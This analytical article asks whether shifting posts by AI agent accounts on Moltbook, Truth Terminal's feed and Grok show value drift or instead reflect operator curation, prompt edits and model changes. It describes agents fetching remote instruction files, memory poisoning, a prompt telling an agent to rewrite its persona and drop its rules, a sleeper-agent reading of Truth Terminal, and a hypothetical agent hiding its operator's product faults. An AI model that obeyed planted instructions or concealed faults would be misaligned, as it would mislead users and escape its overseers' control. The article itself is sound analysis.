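# AI agents on social media as evidence about value drift

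## AI accounts that post for months, and what value drift would mean for them

An agent account is a social-media account that uses a language model to generate its posts and keeps one identity over weeks or months. A language model is a program that produces likely continuations of the text it receives. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act, for instance by saving files, browsing the web or posting to a website. Every agent account has an operator, the person or team that sets it up, pays for it and can change it.

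The best-known individual account is Truth Terminal, which Andy Ayrey started on X in 2024. Its posts come from a model further trained on texts he chose. It became famous for posts preaching an invented religion based on an old internet joke, and for the cryptocurrency that became associated with it. The best-known group of agent accounts is on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026.

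People who follow AI accounts for months often find that the posts change. An account that used to joke may begin to preach, or a forum may move from debating consciousness to discussing software faults. A visible shift is any change over time in what an account publishes, whatever its cause. Whether a visible shift is evidence that the agent's values have changed, without anyone making them change, depends on how the posts are produced.

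### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook looks like Reddit, with accounts that post in topical boards ("submolts"), comment and vote. Its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, opened it in late January 2026 on the premise that agents would post and people would only watch. In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 429 posts before the site's rapid growth began on 30 January, about 8,000 by the end of that day and 44,411 by the end of the next. The most widely shared posts showed agents musing on their own existence, founding a crustacean-themed religion and, in one case, proposing a secret language that people could not read. The secret-language post was a hoax. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a person had used a hole in the site's database to write under an agent's name, and people have doubted who writes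 Moltbook's posts ever since.

Meta bought the site in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and took Schlicht and Parr into Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research unit. Moltbook was still running on 1 October, when it listed 2.92 million registered agents, only 214,000 (7.3%) with a verified human owner, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis in a Brazilian magazine. Registration is a poor measure of activity. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. In November, Charles and Gherman (2026), in *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous*, still described Moltbook as a live platform.

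The topics agents post about have changed a good deal. Exame collected 24,538 posts from 28 January to 1 October, at four fixed hours each day, and sorted them by keywords in the title and opening lines. Between the early, viral phase and the period from June to September, the share of posts containing terms related to consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, and mentions of the crustacean religion fell from 16.7% to 0.7%. Posts about engineering agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%, and those about security and permissions rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. Keyword sorting is imprecise and the categories overlap, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

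The percentages for June to September largely describe the habits of ten accounts, so the platform's visible shift from agents wondering what they were to agents getting on with their work may not mean that agents in general changed. Those ten accounts wrote 52% of the sample's posts in that period, whereas the ten busiest accounts in the viral phase wrote 6%. The timing doesn't point to the new owner either, since the sharpest change came in June, months after the sale.

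Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, free, open-source software that an operator installs on a computer or server and connects to a language model. The software keeps an agent's character and history in a folder of plain text files. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions. SOUL.md, the persona file, describes who the agent is and how it should behave. MEMORY.md holds long-term notes, and a separate dated file holds each day's raw notes. According to the OpenClaw documentation, at the first turn of a new session the software copies the instruction and persona files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's notes on running such agents, calls this set of files the scaffold.

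Both the operator and the agent can edit all of these files. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the persona file that a new agent starts with, ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve" and includes an instruction to tell the user about any change.

OpenClaw agents were suited to a social network because they had a heartbeat, a timer that woke the agent at set intervals, by default every 30 minutes, to work through a short checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. To join Moltbook, an operator pointed the agent to an instruction file on the site. Following that file, the agent added an instruction to its checklist to fetch and follow another file from moltbook.com once at least four hours had passed since the last visit. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the instruction on his weblog, remarked that people had better hope the site's owner stays honest and nobody breaks into the site.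 A later version, shown on *Molt Skills*, a page in ClawHub's directory of OpenClaw add-ons, cut the interval to 30 minutes. By November 2026 OpenClaw's developers had replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs. The new default check, described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, still runs every 30 minutes, but the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md.

### The path of a post

Take an invented agent, Pincer, which wakes on a Tuesday and ends by publishing a post on Moltbook about backups.

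The model writes each post using its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how probable each continuation of a text is. Running the model does not change them. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, a paper on what can go wrong when agents manage their own notes, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore call such agents "stateless" unless someone adds a memory. Nothing carries over from Monday's run to Tuesday's except what the software includes in the model's input again.

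The model's context is everything it reads when it generates a given text. Pincer's context begins with the instruction and persona files, in which the operator has described a dry-witted systems administrator. Memory comes next. This is text that Pincer saved in earlier sessions, including a note that a post about lost files drew many replies. The last part is live material, which includes the prompt from the timer, the file from moltbook.com, the current feed, and the replies to Pincer's earlier posts. The operator has little control over this part. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of security on Moltbook, points out that the site's ranking and threads determine which ideas and instructions an agent comes across.

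The model generates a draft from this context. A draft is any text it produces for possible posting, whether or not anyone publishes it. The software usually picks each next word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same context can produce a post about backups on one run and a complaint about backups on the next. Exame found 651 comments on popular posts that seemed to contain exposed instructions or drafts, some of which opened with a remark that the user wanted a short and genuine comment.

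Before a draft is published, the operator can discard it or ask for new ones until one suits. This is curation, and Ayrey practised it with Truth Terminal. Posts on Moltbook may or may not be curated, and readers can't tell which from the post alone. OpenClaw's default instruction file, *AGENTS.md*, lists tweets and public posts among the things an agent should ask about first. But the Moltbook routine encourages regular posting with nobody watching, and an automated review on ClawHub included a warning that the agent could act in public "without the user reviewing each action".

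In the last step, the software publishes the post by sending Moltbook a title, a text, the name of a submolt and the account's key. The site may first require the answer to a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can have a program solve it and then send anything. 10a Labs calls the whole arrangement "delegated agency", meaning that people write the instructions and automated systems carry them out among other such systems, with results that no single person controls. That description seems fair, and it allows for an agent to drift and for many other things to affect its posts.

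### What would count as drift

Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent favours or pursues across comparable situations. "Value" here means a pattern in what the agent does when it could do otherwise, and does not imply feelings or an inner life. Suppose that Pincer's operator sells a backup tool and that other accounts ask about the tool's faults. In February Pincer lists the faults it knows of, whoever asks and however they phrase the question. In August it hides them, again whoever asks, and it does the same for the operator's other products. This is value drift because Pincer's conduct in comparable situations has reversed and the reversal lasts.

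Many changes in the posts don't amount to value drift. If Pincer wrote about consciousness in February and writes about expired permissions in August, its topic has changed, but it may be equally candid about both. If it gives the same answers in lower case and with more jokes, its style has changed. If it was always curt with hostile accounts and now gets most of its replies from them, its situation has changed, and its courtesy would return among friendly accounts. If another agent invites it to play a prophet of the crustacean religion, and it preaches in that thread but answers a question about backups in the next one exactly as it did before, it is playing a role.

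Role-play is hard to classify because a role can last a long time. If Pincer keeps up a persona for months, in every thread and whatever anyone asks, that meets the definition of value drift, which is based on conduct, regardless of any true self behind it. A role that never ends leads to the same choices as a changed value, and those choices affect other people in the same way. Someone who thinks that a language model only ever plays characters may still find this definition too broad.

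Autonomous drift is value drift that comes from the agent's own operation, through its memory, its edits to its own files or its learning, while no person changes anything. Drift that follows from an edit a person caused is not autonomous, even if the agent made the edit. For example, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md パーソナリティガイド*, a guide to writing persona files, gives operators a prompt to paste in that tells the agent to rewrite its own SOUL.md to hold strong opinions and drop every rule that sounds corporate.

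The influence of strangers is harder to classify. Pincer might save a remark from its feed and act on it for months, even though nobody with access to the agent changed anything. Lam and colleagues distinguish drift that arises inside a memory system from outside threats such as memory poisoning, where someone plants false or harmful content for the agent to store. A similar distinction seems sensible here. Ordinary replies that an agent happens to absorb can contribute to autonomous drift, whereas an instruction planted on purpose is a change made by a person through the feed.

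If the weights are frozen, the model responds to identical contexts with identical probabilities in February and in August, so any lasting difference in Pincer's conduct has to come from a difference in its context. If Pincer's own running produced that difference, it has to be in memory, in files that Pincer edited, or in the accumulated record of a long session. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that the model remembers only what is saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state". An operator who restored February's files and showed the agent February's feed would therefore undo the drift. The exception is an agent whose model is trained further on its own posts, because that training changes the weights too. If a person orders the training, the resulting drift is again not autonomous.

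An agent's text files can change a great deal without anyone editing them. By default, OpenClaw runs a background process called dreaming, which scores recent notes and promotes some of them to MEMORY.md, which the model reads at the start of later sessions. Repeated summarising can also distort what an agent has stored, a process that Lam and colleagues call semantic drift. For example, after a few rounds of summarising, a note that the operator wanted no medical claims during one week's promotion might become a rule against medical topics. Semantic drift in this sense is damage to a record, and it becomes value drift only if the agent's choices follow the damaged record and keep following it.

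### From changed posts to changed values

The reasoning that leads from a visible shift to autonomous drift has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The account's posts changed.
2. Nothing but the agent changed.
3. So the agent's values changed.

Anyone with an archive can check that an account's posts changed by more than chance would explain. The argument for value drift depends mostly on the other premise, that the model, the instructions, the feed and the operator's habits stayed the same, and readers can see almost none of these. Even if both premises hold, one must also show that the change in the posts reflects what the agent favours, because the agent may have merely picked up a new subject or manner.

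The difficulty with the second premise can be put in a formula. For a text *x* and a context *c*,

P(*x* is published | *c*) = P(the model drafts *x* | *c*) × P(*x* is let through | the model drafted *x* in *c*).

If the agent posts without review and the site blocks nothing, the last factor is 1 and the posts are the same as the drafts. Otherwise, a reader sees only the product of the factors. On a hypothetical account, 10% of posts were mystical in February and 50% are mystical in August. In February, everything the model drafted was posted. The table gives four histories that lead to the same August posts.

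| What changed after February | Mystical share of drafts | Mystical drafts let through | Other drafts let through | Mystical share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator switched to another model | 50% | all | all | 50% |
| The feed filled with mystical threads | 50% | all | all | 50% |
| The agent saved notes in praise of mystical posts | 50% | all | all | 50% |
| The operator became choosy | 10% | all | 1 in 9 | 50% |

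In the last row, 10 of every 100 drafts are mystical, and the operator publishes all 10 of those but only 10 of the other 90. Half of the 20 published posts are therefore mystical, even though the agent drafts exactly as it did in February. Only the row about saved notes could show autonomous drift, and even there the notes might have changed what the agent writes about without changing its values.

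The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If *p*(*x*) is the share of drafts that are of kind *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the share of posts that the operator wants to be of that kind, then an operator who publishes each draft with probability *k* · *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) gets exactly the mix *q*, where the constant *k* is small enough that no probability exceeds 1. The only requirement is that the model sometimes drafts every wanted kind of text. Selection can also hide a change in the model's drafts, so steady posts don't prove that its values are steady. If the drafts had gone from 10% to 50% mystical, an operator who published one in nine of the mystical drafts and all the others would have kept the account at 10% mystical, and its readers would not have noticed the change.

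Even the operator can be wrong about the second premise, because an agent's model or instructions can change without the operator doing anything. According to the OpenClaw documentation, the software in some configurations falls back on another model when the provider withdraws the operator's default. Agents that fetch their routine from moltbook.com receive new instructions whenever the site's owner rewrites the file. The average across a whole platform can also change through a composition effect, in which accounts join or leave but no single account behaves any differently.

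These explanations require different amounts of work from the operator, and for curation the amount can be calculated. With the *k* that keeps the most drafts, the number of drafts needed for each published post equals the largest value of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). That number is five for the choosy operator in the table. It would be 500 for an operator who wanted half of an account's posts to be a kind of text that the model drafts only once in a thousand tries. The Moltbook account vina published an average of 410 posts a day, by Exame's count, so even five drafts per post would mean reading more than 2,000 drafts every day. No one does that by hand for long, though a short program could do the sorting. At five drafts per post, an operator could quickly read all the drafts for an account that posts a few times a day.

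## How an operator's choice among drafts shapes the posts: Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey has said that he chooses among Truth Terminal's drafts. The account's posts changed suddenly and lastingly in July 2024, three weeks after its first post, when it took up the joke religion that made it famous. With this case, we can ask how much of the change Ayrey's choices could have produced, and how much would have to come from the model.

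### How Ayrey built the account

Truth Terminal grew out of an earlier project. In early 2024 Ayrey, a developer from New Zealand, was spending his evenings in long conversations with Claude Opus, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. He automated these conversations to free up his time, according to Pirate Wires, an online magazine that interviewed him in 2025. He set up two copies of Claude to talk to each other indefinitely. His prompts had given one copy a lot of discussion of self-awareness, while the other copy pretended to be a computer. In March 2024 he launched Infinite Backrooms, a website that eventually held about 9,000 of these conversations. In one of them, the two copies made up a religion around goatse, an obscene photograph that circulated as a prank on early internet forums.

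Ayrey thought the idea would spread and wrote a half-serious research paper about it with Claude as co-author. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, gives the paper's title as *The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism*.

Ayrey then fine-tuned a model, which means he trained it further on a chosen set of texts. The model was a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download and modify. Published accounts differ on what the texts were. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes them as about 500 of the most bizarre Backrooms dialogues together with the paper. Lazar describes them as Ayrey's own conversations with Claude. Pirate Wires agrees with Lazar and adds that Ayrey wanted a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude in his place. But a mistake in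 his code made it select far too many exchanges in which he had said something that made Claude refuse, such as a request for goatse cartoons. These exchanges made up most of the training data, and the resulting model wrote like a bored teenager trying to shock a forum.

The size of the collection is uncertain too. Ayrey told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that it came to perhaps 500 megabytes. That would be more than 80 million words of plain text, far more than 500 dialogues normally contain, so the 500 in one figure may have been copied by mistake from the other. But both the LessWrong reconstruction and Pirate Wires place goatse among the training texts. The model had learned to write about goatse before it had an account, whether through Ayrey's taste or his coding mistake.

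The account first posted on X on 17 June 2024, the date given in both the reconstruction and Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture. Pirate Wires puts the account's opening in July, probably by mistake.

### How drafts became posts

The software showed the model a simulated computer terminal with a command for posting to X. To post, the model generated a line with the command and the tweet's text. The reconstruction reproduces a log in which the terminal also displays a reminder, partly in capitals, that the model sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought and must always return to Twitter. Someone who saw only this log could think the account ran by itself.

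Ayrey described a more hands-on process to Agnew: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts". A branch is one of several continuations that a model generates from the same starting point. Ayrey could steer a text without writing any of it by picking a branch, having the model continue from there, and picking again. The BBC reported in October 2025 that Truth Terminal could not tweet without his input and that he steered it by asking for more responses. According to Lazar, Ayrey also filtered out racism, let sexual content through and chose which people's posts the bot replied to. In Pirate Wires, Ayrey mentions that he doesn't let the bot tweet some material.

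Other statements by Ayrey seem to conflict with this. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, an anonymously edited page and a weak source, reports that in October 2024 he stressed that the bot writes its tweets without his intervention. The statements are compatible if "writes" refers only to the wording. The model may have generated every word the account posted, while Ayrey chose which drafts to post.

Ayrey says in his defence that he picks the draft that best represents the model's intent. This is more scrupulous than picking the funniest or most profitable draft, but it still changes the posts. When drafts from the same starting point differ, he has to judge which is typical, and that kind becomes more common among the posts than it was among the drafts. Suppose he reads five drafts for each post, divides them by whether they concern goatse, and publishes one from the larger group. If the share of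 drafts about goatse rises from 40% to 60%, the share of posts about it rises from 32% to 68%, so his selection nearly doubles the size of the shift.

An operator who judges the model's intent by the account's earlier posts distorts the evidence in a different way. He skips drafts that seem out of character, so the posts keep the same character even while the drafts move away from it.

### How far a choice among drafts can move the posts

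In the earlier example, the operator could discard as many drafts as he liked. Suppose instead that the model generates a fixed number of drafts, *n*, for each post, and the operator publishes exactly one. Each draft has the same probability *p* of containing a given theme, independently of the other drafts. A reader sees only *r*, the share of posts with the theme, and wants to infer *p* from it.

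Take first an operator who likes the theme and publishes a draft that contains it whenever he gets one. A post lacks the theme only if all *n* drafts lack it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives *p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/*n*).

An operator who dislikes the theme publishes it only if he has no alternative, because all *n* drafts contain it. For him

*r* = *p*^*n*, which gives *p* = *r*^(1/*n*).

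No other habit of choosing can lead outside these limits. A post with the theme requires at least one draft with the theme, and a batch in which every draft has the theme allows no other kind of post. The reader can therefore conclude only that

1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/*n*) ≤ *p* ≤ *r*^(1/*n*).

The table applies this to a theme that goes from 10% of an account's posts to 40%.

| Drafts per post | Draft share that fits 10% of posts | Draft share that fits 40% of posts | Draft share that fits both |
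|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | none |
| 2 | 5% to 32% | 23% to 63% | 23% to 32% |
| 5 | 2% to 63% | 10% to 83% | 10% to 63% |
| 10 | 1% to 79% | 5% to 91% | 5% to 79% |

If the operator publishes every draft, a fourfold rise in a theme's share of the posts means a fourfold rise in its share of the drafts. If he chooses between even two drafts, the same rise can happen without any change in the model. For example, if he chooses from five drafts at a time and the model touches on the theme in a steady 20% of its drafts, about 67% of the batches contain at least one such draft. If he picks the theme in 15% of those batches, it appears in 10% of the posts, and if he later picks it in 60% of them, it appears in 40%. He might not notice such a modest change in his own taste. With five drafts per post and a starting share of 10%, the theme would have to fill more than 99% of the posts before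 a reader could be certain that the drafts had changed.

These ranges assume that the drafts are independent. Drafts generated from the same context tend to resemble each other, and the more alike they are, the less the operator's choice can affect the posts. If all five drafts are identical, *p* equals *r* again. The limits also don't apply if the operator keeps asking for drafts until he likes one, because *n* is then not fixed. Finally, the formula treats *r* as known exactly, but a few dozen posts give only a rough estimate of it.

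Ayrey's way of choosing branches gives an operator more control than choosing among finished drafts, and it can make a rare text look like the model's habit. Suppose that a strange text requires three particular turns in a row, and that the model takes each turn one time in five. Without steering, the model produces such a text in 0.8% of its drafts. An operator who reads 15 finished drafts has an 11% chance of finding one. If he instead reads five continuations at each turn and follows the right one when it appears, he succeeds 30% of the time, again after reading 15 texts, and shorter ones.

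This sets the standard that evidence from the account's posts would have to meet, though it doesn't establish how many drafts Ayrey read for a typical post or how much he preferred some subjects to others.

### The shift of July 2024

According to the reconstruction, Truth Terminal posted general thoughts, memes and light jokes from 17 June to 4 July 2024. These posts did not mention goatse or contain the words "goat", "shit" or "4chan". At 6:20 on the morning of 5 July, it posted that it was changing its main source of new information from X to the paranormal board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for crude humour. Shortly before midnight that day, it used the words "shit" and "goat" for the first time. Just after midnight on 8 July, a user of X asked it a question that contained the phrase "deep shitposts". Its reply, a little over three hours later, was its first post to mention goatse.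 For months afterwards, the account described its purpose as promoting the "Goatse Singularity".

The reconstruction presents this sequence as an example of a sleeper agent. The term comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to change their behaviour when a particular cue, such as a date, appeared. In this interpretation, fine-tuning gave the model an obsession that didn't show until something connected with 4chan triggered it. The reconstruction describes the exact mechanism as unclear.

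The training texts make part of this plausible, because they explain why this model could produce the goatse religion when most models never would. But they also count against the idea that the behaviour was dormant. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the model had "a penchant for the goatse gospels" as soon as he turned it on, which, in the magazine's order of events, was before he gave it an X account. If he remembers correctly, the theme was in the model's private output from the start, and its absence from the public posts for weeks needs explaining as much as the outburst that followed.

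Curation could easily have produced this silence. Suppose the account published ten posts a day from 17 June to 4 July, 180 in all. If Ayrey had published drafts as they came, and one in twenty had mentioned goatse, the chance of no mention in 180 posts would have been about one in 10,000. If he had instead chosen each post from five drafts and avoided the subject whenever he could, the chance would have been about 65% even with 30% of drafts mentioning it. But neither the reconstruction nor Pirate Wires reports that he held the subject back, and the model's input could also explain the silence. The model on X was reading other people's tweets through a terminal that kept sending it back to Twitter, and little in that material may have prompted it to mention goatse.

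That makes the change in what the model read important. If Ayrey did connect the account to 4chan on 5 July, he changed the model's context, and a model trained on forum humour then read much more of it. The resulting shift would be a response to a new situation. But the only evidence for the connection is the post itself, which a language model could have generated whether or not it was true. The reconstruction could not confirm that the account had access to 4chan. Its finding that nobody had mentioned 4chan to the bot before rests on a search of public replies, which would have missed direct messages and anything Ayrey typed into the terminal. Lazar notes that the bot received some direct messages.

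Even a false announcement could have affected later posts. If the software showed the model its own recent posts, a post about 4chan would have made further talk of 4chan more likely, and the crude words that followed would have made goatse more likely. The reconstruction suggests something similar when it describes those words as seeding the context. This could happen without anyone's help and would be ordinary behaviour for a language model.

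The user's question can explain why the subject surfaced on 8 July and not a week later. It did not name goatse, but it was a crude joke about depth, which comes close according to the reconstruction. But the question reached the public record through two choices by Ayrey. According to Lazar, Ayrey selected which posts the bot replied to, and Ayrey himself says he selected among the branches it generated. The three-hour delay fits an operator who came back to his desk and worked through some replies, although software running on a timer could also have produced it.

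The reminder in the terminal didn't mention a topic, so it cannot explain why the account settled on goatse rather than, say, dreams. It contained an instruction to keep posting and a warning about getting stuck. The warning suggests that its writer had seen the model repeat itself, and a tendency to repeat itself would help explain why the subject persisted once it had appeared. But the log in the reconstruction is from a post in October 2024, and the reminder may have been worded differently in July.

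In the experiments on sleeper agents, researchers can show that the behaviour appears with the cue and disappears without it. The reconstruction covers only one run of events, with at least three possible cues within three days: the 4chan post, the crude words and the user's phrase. Whatever came just before the first mention of goatse would have looked like a trigger. To test these cues, researchers would have to run the model of July 2024 many times, with and without each text in its context, and count how often goatse appears. They would also have to explain why the behaviour persisted, since a passing cue should leave the model as it was unless later posts, prompts or choices keep the behaviour going.

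The most likely explanation combines three factors. Fine-tuning had made the model prone to write about goatse, the conversation drifted close to it, and Ayrey let the reply through and then many more like it. How much each factor contributed is unknown, but none requires the model to have developed a new preference between June and July, and Ayrey's recollection suggests that it had not.

### The endorsement of $GOAT

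At 22:11 on 10 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, a cryptocurrency enthusiast told it about a new memecoin, a currency based on a joke, with that name and the ticker $GOAT. At 1:16 the next morning, Ayrey publicly asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any. Twelve minutes later it replied that it endorsed the coin. The price soared, and at its peak the coins in circulation were worth over $1 billion on paper.

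Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". As far as anyone has shown, the coin was not Ayrey's. Lazar writes that nobody knew who had created it, but that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar. But the endorsement was a reply to a question the operator had asked, and the operator could choose among the answers.

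Ayrey says that he compared many branches before the endorsement went out. This could make the endorsement more or less credible, depending on what the branches contained. Suppose that he generated 20 independent replies. If all 20 endorsed the coin, a reader could be fairly confident that the model favoured it in that context, because a model that declined more than 14% of the time would produce 20 endorsements in a row with a probability of less than 5%. If the reader knows only that at least one of the 20 endorsed the coin, they learn very little, because even a model that endorsed it in just 10% of its replies would produce at least one endorsement with a probability of 88%. Without the counts, an outsider can't tell whether comparing branches served to survey the model's answers carefully or to find the answer Ayrey wanted.

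Even if every branch agreed, the branches would only show how the model answered that particular question. Ayrey had asked about a coin named after the bot's own invention, soon after other users had begun to celebrate it, and language models often go along with a suggestion they have just read. Asking about an unrelated coin, or asking whether the bot had any objection to this one, would have helped to separate a preference for $GOAT from a tendency to agree. Ayrey also had a stake in the result by the end of the month, since IQ.wiki reports that on 21 October he disclosed holding 1.25 million of the tokens, which he said were gifts he had not traded.

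The endorsement is weaker evidence of value drift than the shift in July, because it hardly departs from what the account had posted before. In July the bot had answered an offer of money from the investor Marc Andreessen with a list of plans that included launching a cryptocurrency, and a later post mentioned a coin of its own, to be called $TRUTH. By October it had been preaching about goatse for three months. The coin combined these two subjects, so the model could endorse it while continuing to write about the same things. A refusal would have been more surprising, and more interesting as a possible sign of change.

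The terminal reminder to keep posting on X had even less to do with this episode. The model could comply by replying to Ayrey, but the reminder gave it no reason to answer yes.

### Changes that the posts can hide

Curation can also conceal a change in the model, as in the earlier example of an account that stayed at 10% mystical. By the formula, with five drafts per post, the share of drafts on a theme could climb from 2% to 63% while the share of posts stayed at 10%. For that to happen, the operator would have to switch from choosing the theme whenever he could to avoiding it whenever he could, but an operator who only tries to keep his account in character may unintentionally hide a smaller change.

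Ayrey's interview with Pirate Wires shows how far Truth Terminal's unpublished text could differ from its posts. He hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma because of some of the material he did not let the bot tweet. In many private conversations, however, the bot had become what the magazine calls "sweet", repeatedly offering to give Ayrey all of its memecoin money. Someone who read only the X account could not have reliably seen either kind of text or tracked how their proportions changed over the months.

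An operator can filter what the model reads as well as what it posts. After $GOAT succeeded, promoters of other coins flooded the account with messages, and Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its dealings with them. If the account posted less about cryptocurrency after that, this would be weak evidence that the model had become less inclined to discuss it, because the model might have promoted a coin as readily as before if a promoter had got through.

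The gentler conversations could also mean that the model itself had changed. By the time of the interview, Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, was building a training programme meant to give AI models "pro-social" values, and Truth Terminal was one of the models it intended to train. The bot was also talking on the lab's forum with people who studied AI consciousness, child development and dreams. Pirate Wires doesn't separate the effects of any new training from those of the forum conversations, and Ayrey had again chosen the examples. If he had already retrained the model, any resulting change in its values was his doing rather than autonomous drift.

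Ayrey may also have replaced the model earlier. Lazar and Agnew call it simply Llama 70b, while the reconstruction specifies Llama 3.1. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the account's first post and two weeks after its first mention of goatse. The version number may be a mistake. If it is correct for the autumn, Ayrey had changed the model by then, and the October posts endorsing $GOAT came from different weights than the July post that first mentioned goatse.

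## Changes to prompts, instructions and models made by people

Ayrey could have moved Truth Terminal to a newer version of Llama without telling anyone, and its followers would have seen only the later posts. People can similarly change an agent account by editing its system prompt or persona file, rewriting an instruction file that many agents fetch, switching the model, or altering the model's settings and tools. Any value drift that results from these changes is not autonomous.

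### How hidden changes look from outside

| Change | Accounts affected | Likely change in the posts |
|---|---|---|
| The operator edits the system prompt or persona file | One | Sudden, in tone, topics or opinions |
| The platform rewrites its instruction file | Most agents on that platform | Within hours or days, mainly in what agents do and how often |
| The operator switches to another model | One | Sudden, in length, phrasing and other habits together |
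| The provider updates the model | Every account that uses it, on any platform | As with a switch, but at about the same time for all of them |
| The operator changes the sampling settings | One | Sudden, towards more varied or more repetitive text |
| The operator adds or removes a tool | One | Sudden at first, then dependent on what the tool finds |

These patterns are only clues, since a big news story can also change many accounts on the same day.

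An operator can miss a provider's model update. Providers often let customers request a model by a general name, which the provider can switch to a newer version at any time. The switch leaves the operator's settings, persona file and memory unchanged, but different weights now generate the posts. Someone who compared the agent's files from before and after the update would find no edit and might wrongly conclude that the agent had changed by itself.

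Sampling settings control how the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities. The best known is the temperature, *T*. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model makes a single choice between opening a post with a joke and opening it with a plain statement, and at a temperature of 1 it chooses the joke 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, jokes fall to about 1%, and at 1.5 they rise to about 19%. An operator could therefore make the account seem to have lost or gained a sense of humour by changing one number.

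### Grok's prompts in 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies to users who tag it. Its answers changed several times in 2025, and outsiders know more about the causes than they do for any other large agent account.

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had asked about other things. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, this stopped after a few hours. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that this person had bypassed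 the company's review process, and that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The company promised stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

Even without the statement, a reader could have guessed that someone had inserted an instruction. A model that had gradually come to focus on South Africa would probably mention it mostly where it was relevant, and would be unlikely to stop within hours. But it was still unclear from the statement which posts the edit had caused. That month, Grok also expressed doubt about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible when The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) was published.

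The shift in July looked much more like a change of values. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives the sequence. In June, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, its prompt called for "politically incorrect" answers. On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the new instructions also required it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Early that month, the account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. On 11 July, it added new instructions for Grok to be more independent and distrust mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

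The answer to a single question could change overnight. When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's next answer to the same question was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns (WBUR, 2025).

The New York Times tested how much of the shift came from the prompts. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They did this through xAI's programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the early July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to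 the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

Published summaries disagree about the other questions. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, moved to the left. The Decoder reports only that Grok still leaned left on those issues, which could be true even if its answers had not moved. A leftward shift would be unsurprising, because an instruction to be politically incorrect does not specify a position on each issue. The model's training determines how it responds to such an instruction.

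The test is good evidence that the prompts mattered, because the reporters could get earlier answers back by restoring earlier prompts. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, also gave much more neutral answers to the same 41 questions. But the test could not bring back an older model, and Musk unveiled a new one, Grok 4, on 9 July, between two of the dates the reporters compared. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's views before answering. Its answers could therefore change whenever Musk changed his mind, even if xAI edited nothing.

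The published prompts were incomplete as well. When xAI explained the antisemitic posts, it blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison found no such instruction in the GitHub history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. After the May episode, heise had also found mainly technical instructions there. An outsider who relied on the published files would therefore have missed at least one edit that xAI considered important.

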